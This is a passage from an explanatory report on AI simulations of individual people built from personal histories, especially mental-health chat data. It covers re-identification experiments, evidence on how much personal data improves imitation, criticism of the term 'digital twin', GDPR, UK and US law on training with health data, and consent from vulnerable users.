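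Unlike that experiment, Wen and Li's tested whether models could name the person behind a text. They collected facts about real people from public web pages and had a model write a simulated interview with each person, 822 in all, including as many of the facts as it naturally could but no names. About 52% of the facts appeared in some form. The five best attacking models, all with web search, still named 47% to 48% of the people. Three models without web search named 15% to 28%, presumably from what they had learned in training.

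Removing half the facts was not enough to protect these people, but they were unusually exposed. They had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and many were journalists, filmmakers or professors. On average, an attacking model confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, whose film credits overlap with many others'. Most of what people tell a mental-health chatbot is not on any web page, so a stranger would find far less by searching. None of these experiments tried to name people from simulated conversations built on private histories.

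Invented details should make re-identification harder, since an attacker cannot tell which details are true and worth searching for. This protection weakens if a company publishes several simulated sessions from the same history, because true details in the prompt will tend to recur while many invented ones will change from run to run. If each session has a 30% chance of mentioning a particular true detail, ten independent sessions have a 97% chance of mentioning it at least once. Publishing only one session per history, with nothing linking it to the others, would remove much of what an attacker gains by comparing sessions.

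A person who already knows the user may not need a search. In *Anonpsy* (2026), raters judged how easily a knowledgeable insider could recognize the patient in a rewritten psychiatric case, on a scale where 3 or more meant a plausible link. Cases that a language model had simply rewritten averaged 2.8, while cases altered by a more structured method of changing the details averaged 1.5. These scores are opinions, not the results of attacks, but they suggest that rewording gives little protection if the sequence of events stays the same. A simulator that re-enacts a real session from its summary may preserve much of that sequence.

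## How much personal data an imitation needs

Each detail added to a person's history makes them easier to recognize. Developers usually justify the details by saying they make the imitation more accurate. Researchers can test this by removing a detail, or substituting someone else's, and checking whether the model's answers get worse. The result also matters legally, because data protection law limits the use of personal data to what the purpose requires.

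### What a survey respondent's record adds

In 2026, the US polling organization Pew gave a language model the demographic profiles and earlier answers of Pew's panelists, then had the model fill in new questionnaires as those people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that these imitations estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

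Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested what such profiles contribute. They used two completed surveys so they could compare each prediction with the real answer. They took 1,000 respondents from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, and used the US part of the 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which 1,513 people answered questions on national identity.

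Every prompt in the main tests contained eight of the respondent's answers to other questions. The researchers added either the respondent's own record (15 fields such as age, income and religion), another respondent's record, a stranger's census record, an invented persona, or nothing. They ran eleven downloadable models on both surveys, and three models hosted by their developers (GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5) on the Pew data, which were already public.

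They scored individual predictions with the Brier score,

Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to option k, and yₖ is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0. For population estimates, the error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the predicted totals to match the real ones. For group comparisons, the researchers took 1,281 clear differences of at least five points between groups in the Pew survey and counted how many the models reproduced.

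The table gives the median results of the eleven downloadable models on the Pew survey. Gains are relative to a prompt with only the eight answers, and a negative gain means the profile made predictions worse.

| Profile added to the eight answers | Gain in individual predictions (Brier × 100) | Gain in population estimates (points) | Group differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.6% |
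| Own record, 15 fields | 2.56 | 0.74 | 41.8% |
| Own record, 10 fields | 2.50 | 1.07 | 40.0% |
| Another respondent's, 10 fields | −1.95 | 0.38 | 10.7% |
| Census record, 10 fields | −1.44 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| Own record, 4 fields | 1.31 | 0.75 | 31.3% |
| Invented persona, 4 fields | −1.49 | 0.77 | 18.0% |

A person's full record improved predictions of that person's answers by only about 3%. It improved population estimates by less than a point, and an invented persona did equally well. With the eight answers alone, the population estimates were off by 22 to 51 points, while a simple statistical model missed by about 2. The statistical model had the advantage of training on other respondents' answers to the same question, which a pollster would not have for a new question.

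Only group comparisons clearly needed the person's own record, and even with it the models missed more than half of the differences between groups. Adding the person's earlier answers helped almost not at all. When Wang and colleagues gave seven of the models the full record and no answers, the models reproduced 40.4% of the differences, compared with 41.8% when they also had eight answers.

Some newer and larger models may make better use of personal data. A person's record improved individual predictions about twice as much for GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra as for the median downloadable model. For GPT-6.1 Terra, a stranger's record improved population estimates only a third as much as the person's own record did. But using a hosted model means sending the record to another company.

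### What the record costs in privacy

Wang and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 Pew respondents had a combination of details that nobody else in the full survey file of 6,878 people shared. Four fields (region, sex, age group and education) singled out 0.1% of them, and the eight answers singled out 18%. The fields and answers together singled out 90%, because the fields separated most of the people who had given the same answers.

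These people are unique only within the file. The typical combination of the four fields fits about 1.5 million US adults, and an attacker would need another source for the person's survey answers. Still, trimming a profile does much less to reduce uniqueness when the prompt includes those answers. Cutting the record from 15 fields to four lowers the share of people who are unique from 95% to 0.1% on the record alone, but only from 100% to 90% with the answers included.

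A pollster who wants population estimates can leave each person's record out of the prompt and use it afterwards to sort the answers by group. A profile used for group comparisons needs only the fields that define the groups. When researchers dropped religion and four other fields, the models reproduced 13% of the differences between religious groups, down from 23%. The share fell only slightly for comparisons based on the remaining fields.

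### Answers that follow the label

Much of the gain in the group comparisons came from stereotypes, so they justify using the record less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues showed this by giving the model each respondent's answers with someone else's profile. The predictions reproduced 36% of the real group differences when sorted by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% when sorted by the respondents' actual groups.

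For example, the rate of owning stocks or funds outside a retirement account was 45 points higher among people with incomes of $100,000 or more than among those earning $30,000 to $50,000. Prompts that showed these two income ranges produced predictions 51 points apart. When the researchers grouped the same predictions by the respondents' real incomes, the gap was 2 points.

Labels worked better for circumstances than for opinions. With the correct record, the models reproduced 76% of differences in matters such as savings and debts but only 22% of differences in attitudes. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, yet seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so. The models did worst on religion in the Pew survey and ethnic origin in the ISSP, both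 of which the law specially protects as sensitive data.

These models mostly made groups look too similar. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's twins instead exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The results may differ because of how the answers were collected. Suppose a model gives every member of one group a 55% chance of saying yes and every member of another a 45% chance. Averaging the probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a gap of ten points. Pew drew one answer per twin. In the extreme case, where the program always picks the more likely answer, everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no.

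### Twins built from 500 answers

Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. Participants took nearly two and a half hours on average to answer them. In the dataset's first test, the twins were 72% accurate on answers held back from them, which was 88% of participants' own accuracy in reproducing their earlier answers.

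That test did not show how much the 500 answers had contributed. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and gave their twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including how willing people were to share a news article and how likely they were to apply for a job.

| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
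|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so an answer that is one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629. The difference between 0.746 and 0.748 could be chance. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had digital twins that did the same. The long history improved the correlation, though 0.197 is about as weak as the correlation between height and intelligence. The average answer of all the twins estimated public opinion about as well as asking ten people.

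A summary one tenth as long as the full history worked about as well, so a developer could send the model much less text. Someone would still have to collect the answers first.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins' answers varied less than people's, and they were closer to the answers of twins built from demographics alone than to the real participants' answers. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers were also too well informed, too rational, and too favourable towards people and technology. They rated online ad targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy than the participants did, so a company that used twins to predict whether customers would mind a new use of their data might underestimate the objections.

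### Why longer profiles help so little

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If most people choose 6 on a seven-point scale, an imitation that always chooses 6 will look accurate without using any personal data. In all four datasets studied, the average of other people's answers predicted a person's answers more accurately than a language model's imitation of that person did.

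They then measured how well the twins predicted the deviations. In the data from Peng and colleagues' studies, twins given no information about the person explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations. Demographics raised this to 2.2%, and the full history to 4.4%.

Some of the rest is unpredictable noise. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variance was stable. Of this, 6.4 percentage points came from people's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than others. The other 54.8 points came from their views on particular questions, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

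A general description of someone therefore gives little information about most of their particular opinions. But the histories contained information that the twins did not use. A standard statistical method, given the same histories and other participants' answers to the question, explained 9.0% of the variance in one comparison, against 4.4% for the twins, and 15.4% in another, against 5.3%.

In Ahn and colleagues' study, two models fine-tuned on participants' answers recovered less of the question-specific part of the variance than the same models without fine-tuning. In one case, the amount recovered fell from 5.67 percentage points to 0.52. Fine-tuning on personal records may add the risk of memorization without improving the imitation of any individual.

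### When personal data does help

The best-known evidence for rich histories comes from the interview-based twins built by J. S. Park and colleagues. The twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Wang and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that interviews and earlier answers predict people better than demographics do. But the 85% figure doesn't measure how much the interviews added, because average answers can also score well. Peng and colleagues note that the data are not public, so outsiders cannot easily check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

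The Dutch study *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used people's survey answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. In one of two tests, with 500 people, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly with no personal data and 50.7% with 34 background facts. A summary of earlier answers raised this to 52.1%, and adding the earlier answers most relevant to each question raised it to 53.1%.

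Personal data also brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the real one. However, Jia and colleagues did not test other people's profiles or invented ones, which might have produced the same improvement. They also favoured participants who had answered many questions, which probably improved the twins' results.

The data's relevance seems to matter more than its amount. In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific variance on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 questions about other things. A developer who knows which questions a twin will have to answer could therefore leave out most of the person's history. This helps less with a simulator of mental-health users, because the most relevant records are probably the most sensitive.

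DIAL shows another benefit of real data. Models that had not trained on real sessions simulated users who were too compliant, and fine-tuning corrected this. This is good evidence for training on real conversations to imitate how users behave in general, but it does not show that each simulated session needs a real person's profile and messages. Running the same chatbot tests with invented profiles would help show whether it does.

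### The harm of an inaccurate imitation

A twin's inaccuracy may hinder an attacker, but it creates a separate harm when other people treat the twin's answers as the person's own. A twin that negotiates or dates on someone's behalf can commit them to things they would have refused, or put off people they would have liked. The person may never see the conversation and so have no chance to correct it.

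The danger is greatest when people cannot speak for themselves. Some ethicists have proposed predicting the treatment preferences of incapacitated patients from their digital records. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, worry that relatives will defer to a system that mimics the patient, even when they have relevant information that the system lacks. Relatives also guess wrong, so a more accurate predictor could still improve decisions. But imitating the patient's voice adds no evidence about what the patient wants, and it could make a weak prediction hard to overrule.

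Even if an AI imitated someone's answers accurately, one objection would remain, which is that the person had not been asked. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but says the point of polling is to ask real people for their views.

### The case against the word "twin"

Annoni and colleagues argue that calling these systems "digital twins" encourages misplaced trust. They consider three things the name could mean and conclude that current systems fit none of them. A digital twin might produce answers that people who know the person would recognize as that person's. It might draw on the information that shaped the person's life and act consistently across work, friendships and family. Or it might have experiences like the person's.

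Their evidence on recognizable answers is limited and comes mainly from one model, which other researchers had fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Those researchers asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on his work picked out his answer from the five only about half the time, which is well above the 20% expected from guessing but far from reliable. Readers of his philosophy blog did about as well. That study appeared in 2024, and models have improved greatly since. In Wellyanto and colleagues' more recent study, most of the friends did not suspect an AI, but this does not show that they recognized a particular friend.

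The survey experiments support Annoni and colleagues better than the Dennett study does, because they test what twins say instead of how twins sound. A twin could copy someone's style well enough to pass a recognition test and still get their opinions wrong. Such a twin would be more dangerous than an unconvincing one, so passing the test would not make the name safe to use.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Nobody expects the digital twin of a jet engine to have experiences, so it is unclear why the word should imply them here. Annoni and colleagues also object that a trained model is a snapshot of a changing person, but a system that keeps its records in the prompt can add new ones, as PersonaTwin does. Engineers expect a digital twin to receive continuous data and to match its original to a measured degree, a simpler test that most person simulators would fail.

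It is unknown whether the name "twin" itself causes harm. Annoni and colleagues cite experiments in which calling crime a "virus" or a "predator" changed the policies people preferred, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to study how users react to different names for these systems. They discuss the alternatives "role-playing system" and "linguistic pattern engine". Voinea and colleagues, whom they criticize, object to "twin" for the opposite reason, because a twin is a different person, whereas these systems are designed to simulate one specific individual. They prefer "AI Simulated Mind". That name describes the developers' goal, which the measured correlations suggest is still far off.

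## The legal basis for training on a person's history

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a simulator on chats from its mental-health app, which has users in Berlin, Manchester and Seattle. For the German users, it must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. For the British users, it must follow the UK GDPR, which is largely the same. Both laws apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in those places, and both forbid using personal data without a legal basis. American law, by contrast, generally allows a company to use the data it holds unless a particular statute or one of the company's own promises prevents it.

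### Whether the chats are personal data

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means reasonably likely to be used. Chats stored under a user's account are clearly personal data.

Removing the names from records rarely stops them from being personal data for the company itself. As long as the company keeps the accounts or a key that links the records to them, the GDPR treats the records as pseudonymised personal data. Removing the names is also a use of personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for that step as well.

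The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*, settled in principle a question that lawyers had disagreed about, which was whether pseudonymised records are personal data for an outsider who receives them without the key linking them to individuals. After a Spanish bank failed, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them in pseudonymised form to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about the transfer.

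The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the commenters, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the agency could identify the commenters when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The Court also held that an opinion is so closely linked to its author that no further analysis of its content is needed to show that it relates to that person. Most of what people write to a therapy-like chatbot would meet that description. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the regulation's definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's.

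A university that receives de-identified chats from the app could therefore argue that the GDPR does not apply to its copy. The app's owner could not, and would have to tell users that the university receives their chats. The university's argument also depends on re-identification being unrealistic, which is harder to defend now that AI agents can trace some redacted interviews back to the scientists who gave them. It is unclear how a court would treat chats from private individuals, who leave less of a public record.

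### Why legitimate interests are not enough

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases, and a company in this position would probably consider contract, legitimate interests or consent. Contract is a poor fit because it covers only what is necessary to provide the service the user signed up for, and the app can hold a conversation without training a simulator on it.

Relying on legitimate interests would let the company train without asking anyone, provided it met three conditions. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets these out for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. It must need the data for that interest and have no less intrusive way of pursuing it. The users' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. Testing a chatbot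 before people in distress use it is an easy interest to defend. The third condition is harder to meet because it takes account of what users could reasonably expect, and few people who describe self-harm to a chatbot expect a model to learn to write as they do.

Passing this test would still not make the training lawful. Article 9 prohibits using health data and other sensitive data unless one of ten conditions applies, and legitimate interests are not among them. In *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (2023), the Court of Justice confirmed that anyone using health data needs both an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 condition.

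The EDPB quotes an earlier ruling against Meta that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. This largely rules out the defence that most of the company's chats concern work, sleep or the weather. The Court also reads "health data" broadly. In 2024 it held that an online order for a medicine sold only in pharmacies can reveal something about the customer's health, so having an account with a mental-health app probably does too.

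The law is more open to argument when a developer collects health data by accident. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts, partly because it read the Article 9 prohibition narrowly for sensitive details that Meta had not targeted. That ruling was preliminary and concerned only public posts, whereas an app that invites people to talk about their depression seeks health data on purpose.

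Most of the ten conditions are irrelevant here. One allows the use of health data to provide care, but only under the responsibility of someone bound by professional secrecy. Training a simulator is, at best, only indirectly related to caring for the person whose chats it uses. That leaves explicit consent and scientific research.

### What valid consent requires

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for health data it must also be explicit. The company must be able to prove that it obtained such consent.

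| Requirement | What the app has to do | How a sign-up form could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Let people refuse and still use the chatbot | Making training a condition of getting support |
| Specific | Ask about training separately from other uses | One box for support, research and marketing |
| Informed | Say who will use the chats and for what | Mentioning only "improving our services" |
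| Unambiguous | Wait for the person to act | A box that is already ticked |
| Explicit | Have the person agree to a clear statement about their health data | Treating continued use of the app as agreement |

Distress and dependence can also undermine free choice, and people must be able to withdraw as easily as they agreed.

The rules on informing users are the hardest to apply to a simulator, because the GDPR does not specify how much of the technology a user has to understand. At a minimum, users seem to need to know that a model will learn to produce messages like theirs, that it may receive their own history as input, and that other companies may receive some of the text. The users whose sessions went into DIAL had opted in to research use of their de-identified data. If a European app's consent form disclosed only that, a regulator could accept the separate opt-in and still find that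 the word "research" did not inform users they would be imitated.

However it is worded, a user's consent also doesn't cover other people whose health the user writes about. A woman who describes her sister's overdose can agree to the use of her own data, but she can't give explicit consent for her sister. Removing the sister's name helps only if nobody can reasonably identify her from the rest of the story. Strictly applied, Article 9 requires a separate condition for the sister's data, and it is difficult to see which one a commercial developer could use.

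### When the research rules help

The GDPR allows the use of health data for scientific research without consent, but only on the basis of an EU or national law that provides safeguards. The rules therefore vary between countries. Germany's federal data protection act permits this use if the research needs the data and the researcher's interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned. In the UK, the research must be in the public interest and unlikely to cause substantial damage or distress. Researchers also can't use the data to make decisions about individuals, unless the project is approved medical research.

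The research rules can also make consent easier to obtain. Under the GDPR's preamble, people can consent to an area of research instead of a single project, because researchers may not know every purpose in advance. The research must follow recognized ethical standards. The UK wrote this into law in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also states that scientific research can be commercial.

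People disagree about whether training a simulator counts as scientific research, and the answer may differ between parts of the same project. A study that tests whether simulated users predict chatbot failures, and publishes its methods and results, looks like research. Running the finished simulator every week to decide which version of a product to release looks more like quality control. The European Commission tried to change the definition of scientific research in its 2025 reform proposal, but the member states' first compromise text removed the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

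### How much of the history the company may use

Article 5 requires data minimization, which means a company may use only the personal data necessary for its purpose. This duty applies whatever the legal basis, so a user's consent does not entitle the company to take everything. A developer must also complete a written impact assessment before using health data on a large scale, and would normally have to justify each type of data in it.

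The experiments on the value of personal data bear on this duty. A pollster who wants only national totals would struggle to show that real records are necessary when models do about as well with invented personas. DIAL's developers have a better case for fine-tuning on real sessions than for putting a real person's history into each simulated session. A regulator could reasonably ask them to try invented profiles before it accepts that real histories are necessary.

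### Whether the trained model is personal data

If the finished weights are personal data, like the chats used to train them, the company also needs a legal basis to store, run or sell the model, and the people in the training data have rights over it.

According to the EDPB, a model cannot be anonymous if its developer designed it to provide information about people in its training data. The Board's examples include a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. The Board does not discuss text, but its reasoning seems to extend to a private adapter trained on one person's messages to write like them.

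An adapter shared by thousands of users counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from its weights is insignificant, and so is the chance of obtaining that data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Both chances must be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average. A shared adapter like DIAL's is most likely to fail this test for users whose data contains unusual, recurring details.

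Regulators have to consider the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have the model. They may ask for less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. The Board adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that were tried. A company that has only searched for verbatim copies therefore has little evidence that a former partner would not recognize a paraphrased story.

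In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority made the best-known case that a large language model stores no personal data. The model breaks text into fragments and keeps only numerical relationships between them, so it has no record of a person that anyone could look up, as they could in a database. On this view, data protection law applies to the training data, the prompts and the outputs, but not to the weights, and unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

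The Hamburg paper is right that a true statement in a model's output does not prove that the model stored it. Tests on untuned models showed that many apparent extractions are good guesses. But the argument about storage format is weak because, as the EDPB notes, information in a coded or machine-readable form can still relate to a person. When an attacker can recover a third of the phone numbers that appeared in only one training email, it matters little in practice that the model does not keep them in a table. The argument that a model is not a database is more convincing for a model trained on vast amounts of text than for one fine-tuned on a small set of conversations.

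Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorized by OpenAI's models were copies fixed in the weights. In the same month the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the images. These were first-instance rulings on different models under different statutes, and neither settles whether weights are personal data. The EDPB's opinion doesn't settle it either, because it guides EU regulators but doesn't bind the courts or the UK's regulator.

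Whether a model contains personal data affects what happens if a company trained it unlawfully. Regulators can order the company to delete the data it used unlawfully or, if that is not possible and the order is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. The EDPB expects a second company that acquires a model containing personal data to check how the first one made it. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training broke the law.

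Whether a model's weights contain personal data matters less if the simulator also puts a person's history in the prompt, because that history is personal data for the company that holds it. A false message can also be personal data. The European Data Protection Board accepts that data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred them, so a confession that a simulator invents and attributes to a real user could still fall under the GDPR.

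### The Replika decision

On April 10, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Users can have Replika act as a confidant, a therapist or a romantic partner. According to the EDPB's notice on the fine, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data by February 2, 2023, when the authority ordered the app blocked. It also had an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks, although it said minors could not use the service. The age checks it introduced later were deficient.

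According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*, Luka's policy referred vaguely to contract, consent and legal authorization as legal bases without matching them to particular activities, such as developing Replika's language model. A developer therefore can't list several bases and decide later which one covers training.

The articles that the Garante found Luka had infringed do not include Article 9, so the decision does not settle what condition would allow training on intimate chats. The authority also reserved the legal bases across the model's life cycle for separate proceedings, and its press release on the fine announced a new investigation into how Luka trained the model. According to a note on the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a court challenge to the fine is pending.

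### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). None of the data protection changes is law yet. The Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October.

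The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the existing definition but added rules on pseudonymisation. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party who cannot identify the person. They would become personal data again if that party passed them to someone who can. This would write much of *EDPS v SRB* into law. Contractors who handle data on a company's behalf would remain fully covered.

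The more controversial clause is Article 88bis, which would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states still opposed an earlier version. The privacy group noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), argues that AI companies' commercial interests would now generally override people's rights, and that the safeguards in the clause only repeat existing duties. Cornelißen reads the clause as keeping the balancing test, because the clause refers to the part of Article 6 that contains the test. If so, the change is smaller than noyb fears, but it would still make it harder to object to AI training in principle.

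Neither reading would help the mental-health app much. The Council's exception for sensitive data covers only data that end up in a training set incidentally. A developer who finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. An app that collects conversations about mental health would still need explicit consent or a research exemption.

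### The United States

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law of 1996, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors working for any of these. Many Americans assume it protects anything they say about their health, but it usually does not cover what they tell an app they downloaded themselves. It may cover the same conversation if a hospital offers the app to its patients.

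HIPAA also stops applying once the data are de-identified. One way to de-identify data is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full dates and most locations smaller than a state, provided the company does not actually know that the rest could identify someone. A history that describes a night-shift nurse with twins could meet this standard. Under the GDPR, the same history would remain personal data if someone could reasonably work out who the nurse was.

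Research ethics rules leave a similar gap. When a participating federal agency conducts or funds research on people, the Common Rule usually requires informed consent and review by an ethics board. It does not treat a study of existing records as research on human subjects if the investigators cannot readily identify anyone. A company that tests its own product with its own money is generally outside the rule. The ethics board at NYU's medical school approved the DIAL study. That approval is a real safeguard, but it does not provide a legal basis under the GDPR or replace the consent that a state law may require.

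For most apps, the main federal constraint is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 the online counselling company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private. The FTC can also make companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, because it had allegedly misled people about how it used the photos. Both cases ended in settlements, so they show what the FTC will demand more clearly than what a court would order. The FTC's case also depends heavily on what the company has promised, so it is much weaker against an app that clearly discloses its training from the start.

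State laws come closer to the European approach. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, requires consent to collect health data beyond what is needed for the service the person requested. It defines "collect" to include any processing, which on its face covers training a simulator. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and users can sue. California treats mental-health apps as healthcare providers under its medical confidentiality law, which restricts the use of medical information for purposes other than care without the patient's authorization. About 20 states also have general privacy laws, most of which require consent for sensitive data such as a mental-health diagnosis.

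These statutes generally exempt de-identified data, so an American developer has a strong incentive to remove identifiers from the chats and argue that no consent is needed. Washington's exemption applies only if the data cannot reasonably be linked to a person and the company publicly commits not to re-identify them. The re-identification experiments suggest that long personal stories may not meet the first condition. Developers and regulators could disagree about this for the same reasons they do in Europe.

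Companies that simulate voices may also have to comply with Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. The Act does not cover typed chats, and a recording is not automatically a voiceprint. A company that clones a user's voice might therefore argue that its model captures how the person sounds without measuring anything that identifies them, but that is difficult to argue about a product whose purpose is to sound like one particular person.

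## Consent from vulnerable people

A consent form can meet every legal requirement and still record a poor choice. It shows that a user had the chance to read the terms and ticked a box, but the user may not have understood them, felt free to refuse, or been in a fit state to decide. These problems are more likely when someone signs up for a mental-health app because they are struggling.

### Understanding

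In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, for mental-health support. Seven believed health privacy rules such as HIPAA protected their conversations. One of them had signed confidentiality papers with past therapists and assumed ChatGPT's terms contained the same promise. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their data, and 13 had never read a privacy policy.

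Some participants pictured training as a system that constantly learns from a big database of conversations. Someone who pictures it this way and agrees to "improve the service" would expect the chatbot to give better replies, and would have no reason to expect a model that writes messages as if it were them.

One man felt safe because his life was "nothing special" and would disappoint anyone who broke into his data. His reasoning is sensible for hackers but not for a developer building a simulator, who wants ordinary users' conversations. He worried more about his credit card than about what he had told the chatbot about his weight, a subject he avoided with his wife. Kwesi and colleagues call this tendency to undervalue emotional disclosures "intangible vulnerability".

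The sample was small and came from an online research platform whose members tend to be young and comfortable with technology, so other users may understand less. A good education doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils, 17 of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. They rated their own understanding of how AI models work at only 3.0 on a five-point scale.

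People would probably understand a simulator better from a demonstration than from another paragraph in a consent form. A company could show users a few messages that a model wrote while imitating an invented user, then ask them to describe in their own words what the model does. The company would need to check that the demonstration does not upset people who are already distressed.

### Freedom to refuse

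Ten of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said professional care was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One was a transgender woman in a rural area who had no friends at the time and few therapists nearby. If an app required consent to model training, she could refuse only by giving up what may be her main source of help. Even an optional request could feel mandatory if it appeared on the sign-up screen, before she had received any help.

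Eleven participants took no steps to protect their privacy, for several overlapping reasons. Seven knew that sharing might harm them but put immediate relief first, and five thought trying to protect their privacy was pointless. A person who believes that companies will take their data anyway may tick "yes" without really agreeing.

Five of the eleven also shared freely because they hoped their experiences would help others. One woman said she did not want other people to go through what she had. This is a good reason to consent, and it would be patronizing to disregard it because she has a mental illness. But she hoped to improve AI in general, so a developer would still have to ask whether she wanted to be imitated.

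A company can reduce the pressure to consent by waiting until after the first few sessions to ask and by stating that the answer will not affect the service. It should also not make the request in the chatbot's voice. Participants tended to assume that a chatbot that sounded caring was accountable in the way a human carer is, so its request could influence them too much.

### Capacity in a crisis and in dementia

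Capacity is the ability to understand the information relevant to a decision, remember it long enough to weigh it, and communicate a choice. It depends on the decision and can change within a day. A mental illness does not by itself remove capacity, but a panic attack or a psychotic episode might remove it temporarily.

Slingshot tells users in its FAQ, included in a document hosted by the US Food and Drug Administration, that Ash "isn't built for crisis situations". People in crisis may use it anyway, and other companies invite such users. New America's *How Mental Health Apps Are Handling Personal Information* reports that Mindspa's privacy policy did not distinguish a crisis from ordinary use, although the app has chatbots meant only for emergencies.

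A woman in Kwesi and colleagues' study said that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN". She wanted a "support mode" that would keep the conversation confidential and let her delete it afterwards. For a simulator, the equivalent would be to exclude crisis sessions from the training data until the user has recovered and agreed to include them.

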